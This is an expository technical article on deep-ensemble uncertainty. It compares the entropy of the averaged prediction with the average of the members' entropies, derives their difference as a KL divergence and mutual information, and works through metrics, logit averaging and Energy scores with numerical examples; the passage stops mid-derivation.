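# Two ways to measure the uncertainty of an ensemble: the entropy of the averaged prediction and the average of the members' entropies

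## Ensembles, uncertainty scores and the two detection tasks

An ensemble is a set of machine learning models that perform the same task, together with a fixed rule for combining their outputs into one prediction. Classifiers assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. In an ensemble of classifiers, each member gives every class a probability, and the usual rule is to average the members' probabilities for each class.

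The members' probabilities also give two common estimates of how uncertain the prediction is. The entropy of the average measures how evenly the members' averaged probabilities are spread over the classes. The average entropy is the mean of the members' individual entropies. The two scores are equal when every member gives the same probabilities and differ otherwise. A practitioner wants to know which score better detects wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data, and what the gap between the scores measures.

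### From logits to an averaged prediction

A neural network for classification ends in a row of numbers, one per class, called logits. Logits can take any value, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

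The exponential grows fast, so a small change in a logit causes a large change in the probabilities. For example, raising the top logit from 2 to 3 increases the probability of its class from 0.665 to 0.844. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed many overconfident predictions to this property. When they fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

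Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a way to get better uncertainty estimates without a new kind of network: train the same architecture M times and average the results. Each run starts from different random weights and goes through the training examples in a different random order. Many older ensemble methods instead gave each member its own random resample of the data, but such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in these experiments resampling made the ensemble worse. So every member trains on everything. (The original recipe also had an optional step, extra training on slightly perturbed inputs, which helped on some datasets and which later descriptions of the method tend to leave out.) The ensemble's output is the averaged prediction,

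$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

where $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$. Two members with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) average to (0.7, 0.3).

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five networks (M = 5) as a default. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the improvement came from the first five.

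A different random start is enough to make the members differ, because training runs of a large network from different seeds settle in separate regions of low error with barriers of high error between them. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain this in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. They call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimates in deep learning, though an ensemble of M members takes M times the computation of one network. They also report that methods needing less computation may recover much of the benefit, and that on familiar data the advantage looks smaller once researchers control for calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

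### Entropy, the maximum-probability score and KL divergence

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which multiplies every value by 0.693 and does not change any ranking. The probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 have an entropy of 1.20 bits. Entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1. It is highest when the probability is split evenly over all $K$ classes, where it equals $\log_2 K$, or 1.58 bits for three classes.

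The maximum-probability score is simpler. It is one minus the largest class probability, $1 - \max_k p_k$, which is 0.335 for the same three probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline for detecting bad predictions, and a decade later Gillis and Trappenberg still treat it as the standard reference point.

With only two classes, the choice between entropy and the maximum-probability score doesn't matter if the score is used only to rank inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) notes that the usual measures of total uncertainty then put inputs in the same order, and that the differences may stay minimal on datasets where only a few classes are ever plausible. With three or more classes, the two scores can disagree. Entropy rates (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) as more uncertain than (0.5, 0.5, 0), at 1.37 bits against 1.00. The maximum-probability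 score, which is one minus the largest probability, reverses the order, with 0.4 against 0.5, because it ignores how the remaining probability is distributed.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same classes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. In the two-member example above, the divergence of the member (0.9, 0.1) from the averaged prediction (0.7, 0.3) is 0.168 bits. In the opposite direction it is 0.222 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It has no upper limit. If $q$ gives almost no probability to a class that $p$ considers likely, that class can dominate the sum. Gillis and Trappenberg identify this as a source of instability.

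Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by summing each member's KL divergence from the averaged prediction. They trained an ensemble on digits and tested it on letters. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

### Why a system needs a single score

An ensemble with five members and a thousand classes produces 5,000 probabilities per photograph. The next step is usually either to accept the classifier's answer or to do something else, such as deferring to a human expert or falling back on a safer, less advantageous option (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*). Hendrycks and Gimpel give the example of a medical diagnosis model that classifies a difficult case with high confidence instead of flagging it for a doctor. The simplest way to automate the choice is to compare one number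 with a threshold. If the application requires a certain accuracy, the developer can adjust the threshold on test data until the accepted answers reach it.

A threshold rule depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or squaring every positive one, gives the same decisions if we change the threshold in the same way. A score can therefore work well even if it is useless as a probability of error.

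As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, researchers usually test an uncertainty score by how well it performs a practical task, partly because nobody can look up the true uncertainty of a prediction.

Misclassification detection is the task of ranking predictions so that wrong ones get higher uncertainty than right ones. The test inputs come from the same source as the training data, and the researcher knows the correct labels.

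In selective prediction, the system ranks inputs by uncertainty, answers the least uncertain ones and declines the rest. The researcher then measures its accuracy on the inputs it answered.

In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the score has to separate inputs unlike the training data from in-distribution (ID) inputs, which resemble it. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) uses OOD inputs that belong to none of the classes the network has learned, so any class the network predicts for them is invalid. Researchers often take good OOD detection as a sign that a score captures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is right.

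### The metrics, on six inputs

Suppose a classifier has processed six inputs, and some uncertainty score has ranked them as follows.

| Input | Uncertainty score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | right |
| C | 0.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.4 | right |
| E | 0.3 | right |
| F | 0.1 | right |

Accuracy is a poor way to evaluate an error detector. The MNIST classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel was wrong on 1.69% of test digits, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been correct more than 98% of the time. They used AUROC instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong predictions the detector catches (the true positive rate) against the share of right ones it flags by mistake (the false positive rate) at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher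 score than a randomly chosen right one.

This makes the AUROC easy to compute by hand. Two wrong and four right predictions form eight pairs. Of the two wrong predictions, A scores above all four right ones, and C scores above D, E and F but below B. Seven of the eight pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. On MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 97% for the maximum-probability score, even though the wrong predictions had an average top probability of 86%. The score ranked the predictions almost perfectly, although 86% is far too high as a confidence in wrong predictions.

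FPR@95 uses one threshold instead of all of them. It is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positives, and lower is better. With two wrong predictions, catching 95% means catching both, so the threshold must drop to 0.6, the score of C. The detector then also flags B, one of the four right predictions, so the FPR@95 is 25%.

FPR@95 depends on which group counts as positive. If the detector must instead accept 95% of the right predictions, it has to accept everything with a score up to 0.7. That includes C, one of the two wrong predictions, so FPR@95 is 50%. AUROC is 87.5% either way. Schweighofer and colleagues found that the uncertainty measures ranked in the same order under FPR@95 and AUROC throughout their experiments, so the choice between the two metrics may matter less for comparing scores than for interpreting the values.

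For selective prediction the usual tool is the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows the accuracy on the remaining inputs as the system declines more and more of them, most uncertain first. On the six inputs:

| Inputs declined | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| none | 4/6 = 0.667 |
| A | 4/5 = 0.800 |
| A, B | 3/4 = 0.750 |
| A, B, C | 3/3 = 1.000 |
| A, B, C, D | 2/2 = 1.000 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 1/1 = 1.000 |

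Declining B lowers the accuracy, because the system gives up a correct answer while C is still in the pool. AUARC is the area under this curve, and higher is better. *CUSP* (2026) spells out the sum: with $B$ inputs and $A_k$ the accuracy after declining $k$ of them,

$$\mathrm{AUARC} = \sum_{k=0}^{B-2} \frac{A_k + A_{k+1}}{2B}$$

For the toy list, this area is 0.731. The best possible order, with both wrong predictions at the top, would give 0.772. Declining inputs at random keeps the expected accuracy at 0.667 throughout and gives an area of 0.556.

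These values are below 1 partly because the sum ends with one input still in the pool. *PredictaBoard* (2025) extends the curve to full rejection, where it sets accuracy at 100%, and the same list would score 0.897 under that convention. Schweighofer and colleagues use only the part of the curve from answering every input to answering the most certain half. With thousands of test inputs, the last step has little effect on the score, but the choice of range still matters, so AUARC figures from different papers are not safe to compare directly.

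OOD detection uses the same AUROC and FPR@95 calculations, with "wrong" in the table replaced by "from a different source". For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed MNIST digits with images of printed letters. Their classifier gave the letters an average top probability of 92%, and the AUROC was 85%.

AUARC can also leave less room than AUROC for one score to beat another. It starts from the classifier's plain accuracy, so when the classifier is good, every reasonable score gets an AUARC near the maximum. Wang and colleagues computed six uncertainty measures from the same sets of predictions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Average AUARC ranged only from 0.976 to 0.982. When the same measures were used to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from images of digits in the SVHN dataset, average AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.830.

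The benefit of using an ensemble also depends on the task. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared a single network with deep ensembles and other methods on ImageNet. The single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but deep ensembles clearly beat it at detecting images from distant datasets, such as close-ups of textures.

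## Two ways to score an ensemble's uncertainty, and the difference between them

Turning an ensemble's probabilities into one entropy score takes two operations, averaging over the members and taking the entropy. The two scores differ only in which operation comes first. The entropy of the average combines the members' probabilities and then takes the entropy of the result:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

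The average entropy takes the entropy of each member and then averages the M numbers:

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{(m)} \ln p_k^{(m)}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the averaged prediction and $p^{(m)}$ is the full row of probabilities from member $m$. Logarithms are natural from here on, so entropies are in nats instead of bits.

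The difference $H(\bar p) - \bar H$ is the disagreement term. Many papers call the entropy of the average total uncertainty, the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement term epistemic uncertainty, but this interpretation does not follow from the formulas alone.

### Four pairs of members

Suppose an ensemble has two members, which assign two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each member has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats, so the average of their entropies is also 0.325 nats. The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the highest possible for two classes.

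| Pair | Members | Averaged prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Undecided | (0.5, 0.5) twice | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Leaning | (0.7, 0.3) twice | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Unequal | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |

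The choice between the scores can change which inputs a system answers. Suppose a system has to decline the more uncertain of two inputs, and its members form the opposed pair on one and the leaning pair on the other. If it uses the entropy of the average, the opposed pair scores higher, at 0.693 against 0.611, and the system declines that input. If it uses the average entropy, the leaning pair scores higher, at 0.611 against 0.325, and the system declines that one instead.

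*JUCAL* (2026) treats each member's output as a point in the simplex, the set of all possible probability rows over K classes. The averaged prediction is the centre of gravity of those points, and its entropy depends only on where that centre lies. The opposed pair and the undecided pair have the same centre, so they get the same score. The average entropy depends on how close each point lies to a corner of the simplex, but not on whether the points lie near the same corner. Two members that both give (0.9, 0.1) therefore have an average entropy of 0.325, the same as the opposed pair.

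### Why the entropy of the average is never the lower one

In the table, the entropy of the average is always at least as high as the average entropy. This holds for any number of members and classes because the function −p log p is concave.

Entropy is a sum over classes of $h(p) = -p \ln p$. The second derivative of $h$ is $-1/p$, which is negative for every positive $p$, so the curve bends downward everywhere. The technical word is concave. If we draw a straight line between two points on a concave curve, the line runs below the curve. The same holds for the mean of any number of points, a fact known as Jensen's inequality:

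$$h\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_k^{(m)}\right) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} h\!\left(p_k^{(m)}\right)$$

For one class of the opposed pair, the left side is $h(0.5) = 0.347$ and the right side is the mean of $h(0.9) = 0.095$ and $h(0.1) = 0.230$, or 0.163. Adding up the inequality over all K classes gives

$$H(\bar p) \;\ge\; \bar H$$

The curve has no straight stretch, so the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average of the members' entropies only if all members predict the same class probabilities. Otherwise, the entropy of the averaged prediction is larger.

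The inequality compares the entropy of the averaged prediction with the average of the members' entropies, so a single member can still be more uncertain than the ensemble. In the unequal pair, the member with (0.6, 0.4) has an entropy of 0.673, while the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.562.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) connects the concavity of entropy to the finding that the averaged predictions of trained networks were consistently less confident than those of the individual members on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagewoof, three sets of labelled photographs. Lower confidence does not necessarily mean better calibration, since the members may not have been overconfident.

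The same inequality holds for many scores besides entropy. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a proof that it holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning any way of scoring forecasts in which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

### The difference as a mean KL divergence

The disagreement term has a second form, which explains its name. It equals the mean KL divergence from each member to the averaged prediction. To see this, start from that mean and split the logarithm of the ratio:

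$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\right) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_k^{(m)} \ln p_k^{(m)} \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_k^{(m)} \ln \bar p_k$$

The first part on the right is minus the average entropy, by definition. In the second part, $\ln \bar p_k$ is the same for every member, so we can do the sum over members first. That sum, divided by M, is just $\bar p_k$:

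$$-\sum_k \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_k^{(m)}\right) \ln \bar p_k = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k = H(\bar p)$$

Putting the parts together,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\right) = H(\bar p) - \bar H$$

In the unequal pair, the member that predicts (0.9, 0.1) has a divergence of 0.072 from the averaged prediction (0.75, 0.25), and the member that predicts (0.6, 0.4) has a divergence of 0.054. Their mean is 0.063, as in the table.

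For the opposed pair, the mean divergence from members to average is 0.368. The mean divergence from average to members is 0.511, and it is a different measure of disagreement. The summed divergence that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used on their digit classifier is the disagreement term times M, the number of members, so it ranks inputs in the same order.

Schweighofer and colleagues write the identity in terms of cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The cross-entropy $-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$ is the expected loss when labels follow $p$ and the forecast is $q$. Suppose one member has exactly the right label probabilities, but nobody knows which. A forecaster who uses the averaged prediction has an expected loss equal to the entropy of the average. A forecaster who knew the right member would still have some loss because the labels are random. Averaged over which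 member is right, that loss equals the average entropy. The disagreement term is the extra expected loss from not knowing which member is right.

### Mutual information and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The disagreement term is also a mutual information, the amount that one random quantity tells us about another. Here the two quantities are a label and the member that produced it. Pick a member at random, each with probability 1/M, and draw a label from that member's probabilities. The chance of getting member $m$ and label $k$ together is $p_k^{(m)}/M$. The chance of member $m$ alone is $1/M$, and the chance of label $k$ alone is $\bar p_k$. Mutual information compares the joint probability with the product of the separate ones:

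$$I(y; m) = \sum_{m,k} \frac{p_k^{(m)}}{M} \ln \frac{p_k^{(m)}/M}{(1/M)\,\bar p_k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_k^{(m)} \ln \frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k}$$

The factors of 1/M cancel inside the logarithm, which leaves the mean KL divergence given above. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) gives the same derivation for any finite set of equally weighted members.

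With the opposed pair, each member is equally likely to produce the label before we see it, so our uncertainty about the member is 0.693 nats. If the label is class 1, the member with (0.9, 0.1) produced it with probability 0.9, and our uncertainty drops to 0.325 nats, so we learn 0.368 nats about the member. With the undecided pair, we learn nothing about the member from the label, since both members produce each label equally often.

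Statisticians call the difference between the two scores the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the members' distributions. For equally weighted distributions, this divergence is defined as the entropy of their mean minus the mean of their entropies. Unlike KL divergence, it is always finite, and it is symmetric, so swapping two members doesn't change it.

When the disagreement term is zero, the members make the same prediction, but that prediction may be uninformed. Two members that both predict (0.5, 0.5) may have learned that the two labels are equally likely, or they may have learned nothing. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes this term, the mutual information, as "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

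### The maximum-probability score also has two versions

We can also compute the maximum-probability score in either order. Averaging the members' predictions first gives $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$. Scoring each member first and then averaging the scores gives $1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_k^{(m)}$.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) derives both versions from zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If labels follow the averaged prediction, $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$ is the chance that the ensemble's answer is wrong. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) gives the same expression for the total uncertainty of a Bayesian classifier under zero-one loss. The second version is the mean chance that a member's answer is wrong when labels follow that member's probabilities.

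Let $c$ be the top class of the averaged prediction. The difference between the two versions is then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\max_k p_k^{(m)} - p_c^{(m)}\right)$$

Each term in the sum measures how far class $c$ falls short of a member's own top class. No term can be negative, so the first version is always at least as large as the second. The sum is zero when $c$ is a top class of every member. If the members share a top class, that class is also a top class of their average, so the two versions are equal.

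For the unequal pair, both members favour class 1, and both versions of the maximum-probability score are 0.25. The averaged prediction gives 1 − 0.75, and the members give the mean of 0.1 and 0.4. The two entropy scores still differ by 0.063. The maximum-probability score is linear as long as the top class stays the same, so its two versions agree however strongly each member favours that class.

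When the members' top classes differ, it again matters whether we average or score first. The opposed pair scores 0.5 if we average first and 0.1 if we score first, while the leaning pair scores 0.3 either way. The two versions therefore rank these pairs in opposite orders, as the entropies do.

With three or more classes, the averaged prediction can give the highest probability to a class that no member ranks first. For example, the member predictions (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) average to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which makes the second class the most likely. The maximum-probability score, one minus the largest probability, is 0.6 for the averaged prediction and 0.5 when averaged over members.

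For an accurate ensemble on familiar inputs, the members probably share a top class most of the time, so the two maximum-probability scores will be identical on most inputs. Any difference in how well they detect errors must come from inputs where the members' top classes differ. The two entropies are not exactly equal on such a large share of inputs, though the difference between them may be small.

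### How large the disagreement term can get

The disagreement term cannot exceed ln M, where M is the number of members. The averaged prediction gives each member weight 1/M, so $\bar p_k$ is at least $p_k^{(m)}/M$ for every class and every member. The ratio $p_k^{(m)}/\bar p_k$ is therefore at most M, so each member's KL divergence from the average is at most ln M, and so is the mean of these divergences. The disagreement term is also the mutual information between a label and the member that produced it, which cannot exceed the entropy of a uniform choice among M members, ln M nats.

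This limit is 0.693 for two members, 1.609 for five and 2.303 for ten. An ensemble reaches it only when no two members give a positive probability to the same class, as with two members at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The opposed pair scores 0.368, a little over half the limit for two members.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, reach the ln M limit by another route. For each class they keep the largest probability that any member gives it, written here as $p_k^{\max}$, and show that

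$$-\sum_k \bar p_k \ln p_k^{\max} \;\le\; H(\bar p) \;\le\; -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln p_k^{\max} + \ln M$$

For the opposed pair, the lower bound is 0.105, the actual value is 0.693, and the upper bound is 0.799. The left-hand side is never larger than the average entropy, so the inequality also implies that the disagreement term is at most ln M. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that disagreement saturates. Inputs at very different distances from the training data may get similar values, because a finite ensemble can only reflect disagreement among its own members. The argument doesn't show how often a trained ensemble gets near the limit.

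The number of classes sets another limit, because the entropy of the average is at most ln K. Subtracting the average entropy from both sides gives

$$H(\bar p) - \bar H \;\le\; \ln K - \bar H$$

The more uncertain the members are individually, the less they can disagree. An uncertain member spreads its probability over many classes, so the distributions of two uncertain members must overlap a great deal and cannot be far apart. Members can disagree strongly only if they are confident about different classes. Xia and Bouganis use this reasoning to explain why the disagreement term can be low on unfamiliar inputs when the average entropy there is high.

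Members (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) favour different classes, as the members of the opposed pair do, but each has an entropy of 0.611. With two classes, the entropy of the averaged prediction is at most 0.693, so the disagreement term for members with this entropy is at most 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082. This pair reaches that limit because its average is (0.5, 0.5). The opposed pair's disagreement term is more than four times as large.

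The limit from the number of classes is the tighter one when the average entropy exceeds ln(K/M), for K classes and M members. With five members, this threshold is 0.693 for ten classes and 5.298 for a thousand classes. The second value is the entropy of probability split evenly over 200 classes.

The limit can still matter for large label sets, because the effective number of classes is usually much smaller than K. If every member puts nearly all its probability on the same three breeds of dog, the averaged prediction does too, and its entropy can hardly exceed ln 3, or 1.099. The disagreement term can then be at most about 1.099 minus the average entropy, however many other classes there are. This tighter limit may be the one that applies to real photographs. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Xia and Bouganis found that the disagreement term varied much less than the average entropy, so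 the entropy of the averaged prediction mostly followed the average entropy.

The two scores must therefore be close when the members are very uncertain. A large difference always comes from members that are fairly confident in different predictions.

### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

So far the ensemble's prediction has been the mean of the members' probabilities. Averaging the members' logits and then applying softmax gives a different prediction and a different entropy.

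A member's log-probability for class $k$ is its logit minus a number that is the same for all classes, $\ln p_k^{(m)} = z_k^{(m)} - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j^{(m)}}$. If we average the logits and exponentiate, these shared numbers become a common factor, which softmax divides out. What remains is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{m=1}^{M}\left(p_k^{(m)}\right)^{1/M}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\prod_{m=1}^{M}\left(p_k^{(m)}\right)^{1/M}$$

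The normaliser $Z$ is at most 1, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean and the ordinary means add up to 1. For the unequal pair, the geometric means are 0.735 and 0.2, so $Z$ is 0.935. Dividing by $Z$ gives the prediction (0.786, 0.214), with entropy 0.519, while the ordinary means give (0.75, 0.25), with entropy 0.562.

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, compare the ordinary and geometric means of the members' predictions. The ordinary mean is the distribution $q$ with the smallest mean divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p^{(m)} \| q)$ from the members, so the disagreement term is the lowest mean divergence that any single prediction could achieve. The geometric mean minimises the mean divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q \| p^{(m)})$. They liken the ordinary mean to a logical "or", since a class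 keeps a good share of probability if any member favours it, and the geometric mean to a logical "and", since a class gets zero probability if any member gives it zero.

A nearly certain member can therefore dominate an average of logits. Suppose three members give (0.999, 0.001), (0.35, 0.65) and (0.1, 0.9). Averaging probabilities gives class 1 a probability of 0.483, so the ensemble predicts class 2, as two of the three members do. Averaging logits gives class 1 a probability of 0.796, because the first member gives class 2 a probability close to zero.

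The inequality between the two entropies can also fail when logits are averaged. Members (0.999, 0.001) and (0.4, 0.6) have an average entropy of 0.340. The entropy of their averaged probabilities is 0.611, but the entropy after averaging logits is only 0.159. Subtracting the average entropy from the entropy after averaging logits can therefore give a negative number, which makes no sense as a measure of disagreement.

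The matching measure of disagreement is the mean of $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \| p^{(m)})$ over the members, which Mucsányi and colleagues include among their uncertainty scores. Since $\ln \tilde p_k$ is the mean of the members' log-probabilities minus $\ln Z$, the mean divergence simplifies to $-\ln Z$. This is 0 when the members are identical and positive otherwise, and unlike the disagreement term it has no upper limit. For members (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999) it is 2.76, while the disagreement term is 0.685 and cannot exceed 0.693.

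Both ways of averaging come with a guarantee about the correct class. Razafindralambo and colleagues study the whole family of generalised means,

$$M_r = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\left(p_k^{(m)}\right)^r\right)^{1/r}$$

rescaled to sum to 1. Setting $r = 1$ gives the ordinary mean, and the geometric mean is the limit as $r$ goes to 0. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, the log-probability that the combined prediction gives to any class, including the correct one, is at least the mean of the members' log-probabilities for it. With logit averaging the reason is short: $\ln \tilde p_k$ equals that mean minus $\ln Z$, and $\ln Z$ is never positive. Outside this range they construct counterexamples. Negative values of $r$ can fail where the members strongly disagree, and values above 1 where they agree. In experiments with deep ensembles on images and text, the best $r$ was close to the range from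 0 to 1, though not always at one of its ends.

The guarantee doesn't establish which end is better, and the answer may depend on the members. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined networks that each process only one kind of input, such as sound or video, and tested them on CREMA-D, a dataset of actors expressing emotions. For every ensemble size from two to eight, averaging logits gave the highest accuracy and averaging the raw probabilities gave the lowest. Calibrating each network before averaging the probabilities narrowed the gap. These results are for accuracy rather than uncertainty scores, and they may not carry over to an ensemble of identical architectures trained on the same photographs, because the members here see different data.

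### Variance, logit scores and Energy

Mucsányi and colleagues implemented fourteen ways to reduce a set of member predictions to one uncertainty number. Besides the entropies, the maximum-probability scores and the divergences, they include the variance of the members' probabilities. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of deep ensembles for forecasting the El Niño climate cycle, adds this variance up over the classes:

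$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(p_k^{(m)} - \bar p_k\right)^2$$

The summed variance ranges from 0 to $(K-1)/K$. It equals the amount by which the averaged prediction's Brier score is lower than the members' mean Brier score. The Brier score is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. In the opposed pair, the members score 0.02 and 1.62 when class 1 is correct, with a mean of 0.82, and the averaged prediction scores 0.50. The difference of 0.32 is the summed variance. It would be the same if class 2 were correct, so we can calculate it without knowing the label.

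The table gives the scores based on logit averaging and the summed variance for the four pairs above, plus the lopsided pair (0.999, 0.001) and (0.4, 0.6).

| Pair | Entropy after averaging logits | Disagreement as −ln Z | Summed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0.320 |
| Undecided | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaning | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |
| Unequal | 0.519 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| Lopsided | 0.159 | 0.421 | 0.179 |

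One confident member gives the lopsided pair the lowest entropy after averaging logits, even though the pair has the second-highest disagreement on both of the other measures.

All of these scores start from probabilities, so they lose some information that the network produced. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, even though the second set is much larger overall. Energy is a score that keeps this information:

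$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Larger logits give a lower Energy, which indicates more confidence. Energy is −2.408 for logits 2, 1 and 0, and −12.408 for logits 12, 11 and 10. An ensemble can use the mean of its members' Energies, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m E^{(m)}$, as Xia and Bouganis did to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They treat each member with its score as a separate detector, and averaging the scores combines detectors that make different mistakes. That reasoning is not specific to entropy or Energy, and they expect other scores that work well on a single network to also improve when averaged.

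The mean of the members' Energies is the counterpart of the average entropy, since both score each member first and then average. We could instead average the logits first and take the Energy of the result, which is never lower than the mean Energy. The difference equals $-\ln Z$, the disagreement measure from logit averaging. For logits (2.197, 0) and (0, 2.197), which give the probabilities of the opposed pair, the mean Energy is −2.303 and the Energy of the mean logits is −1.792. They differ by 0.511, as in the table.

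*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) proposes the Maximum Average Logit as an alternative to the largest averaged probability. This score averages the members' logits for each class and takes the largest average. For a single network, minus the Energy is at least the largest logit and exceeds it by at most ln K, where K is the number of classes.

Mucsányi and colleagues also list the Dempster-Shafer value, which comes from methods that treat exponentiated logits as amounts of evidence for each class. For an ordinary network it is $K / \left(K + \sum_k e^{z_k}\right)$. The sum over classes equals $e^{-E}$, so for one network this value ranks inputs in the same order as Energy. For an ensemble, the two rankings can differ, because averaging the members' Dempster-Shafer values is not the same as averaging their Energies.

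Energy and the Maximum Average Logit require the logits. If a system returns only probabilities, the overall size of the logits is lost, and only the scores based on probabilities can be computed.

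## How ensemble size, member similarity and calibration affect the two scores

The inequality between the two scores holds for any set of members. However, the choices of how many members to train, how to make them differ and whether to calibrate them can each change one score more than the other.

### More members raise the entropy of the average

Suppose every member comes from the same training procedure with a new random seed. Each member's entropy on a given photograph is then a random number with the same expected value, so the average of the members' entropies is an unbiased estimate of that value for any ensemble size. The estimate is noisier with two members than with fifty, but not systematically lower.

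The entropy of the averaged prediction is biased low when the ensemble is finite. Let $\mu_k$ be the probability of class $k$ averaged over infinitely many members. The average of $M$ members varies around $\mu$, and because entropy is concave, this variation makes the expected entropy lower than the entropy of $\mu$. The bias is largest for $M = 1$, when the average is a single member's prediction.

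A second-order expansion shows how large the bias is. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy around $\mu$. The second derivative of $-p \ln p$ is $-1/p$, so a member whose probabilities have variance $\sigma_k^2$ across seeds has an expected entropy of about

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p)] \approx H(\mu) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\mu_k}$$

The left side is also the expected average entropy, so the sum on the right, with its factor of ½, approximates the disagreement term of an infinitely large ensemble. Call it $D_\infty$. Averaging M independent members divides each variance by M, and the same expansion gives

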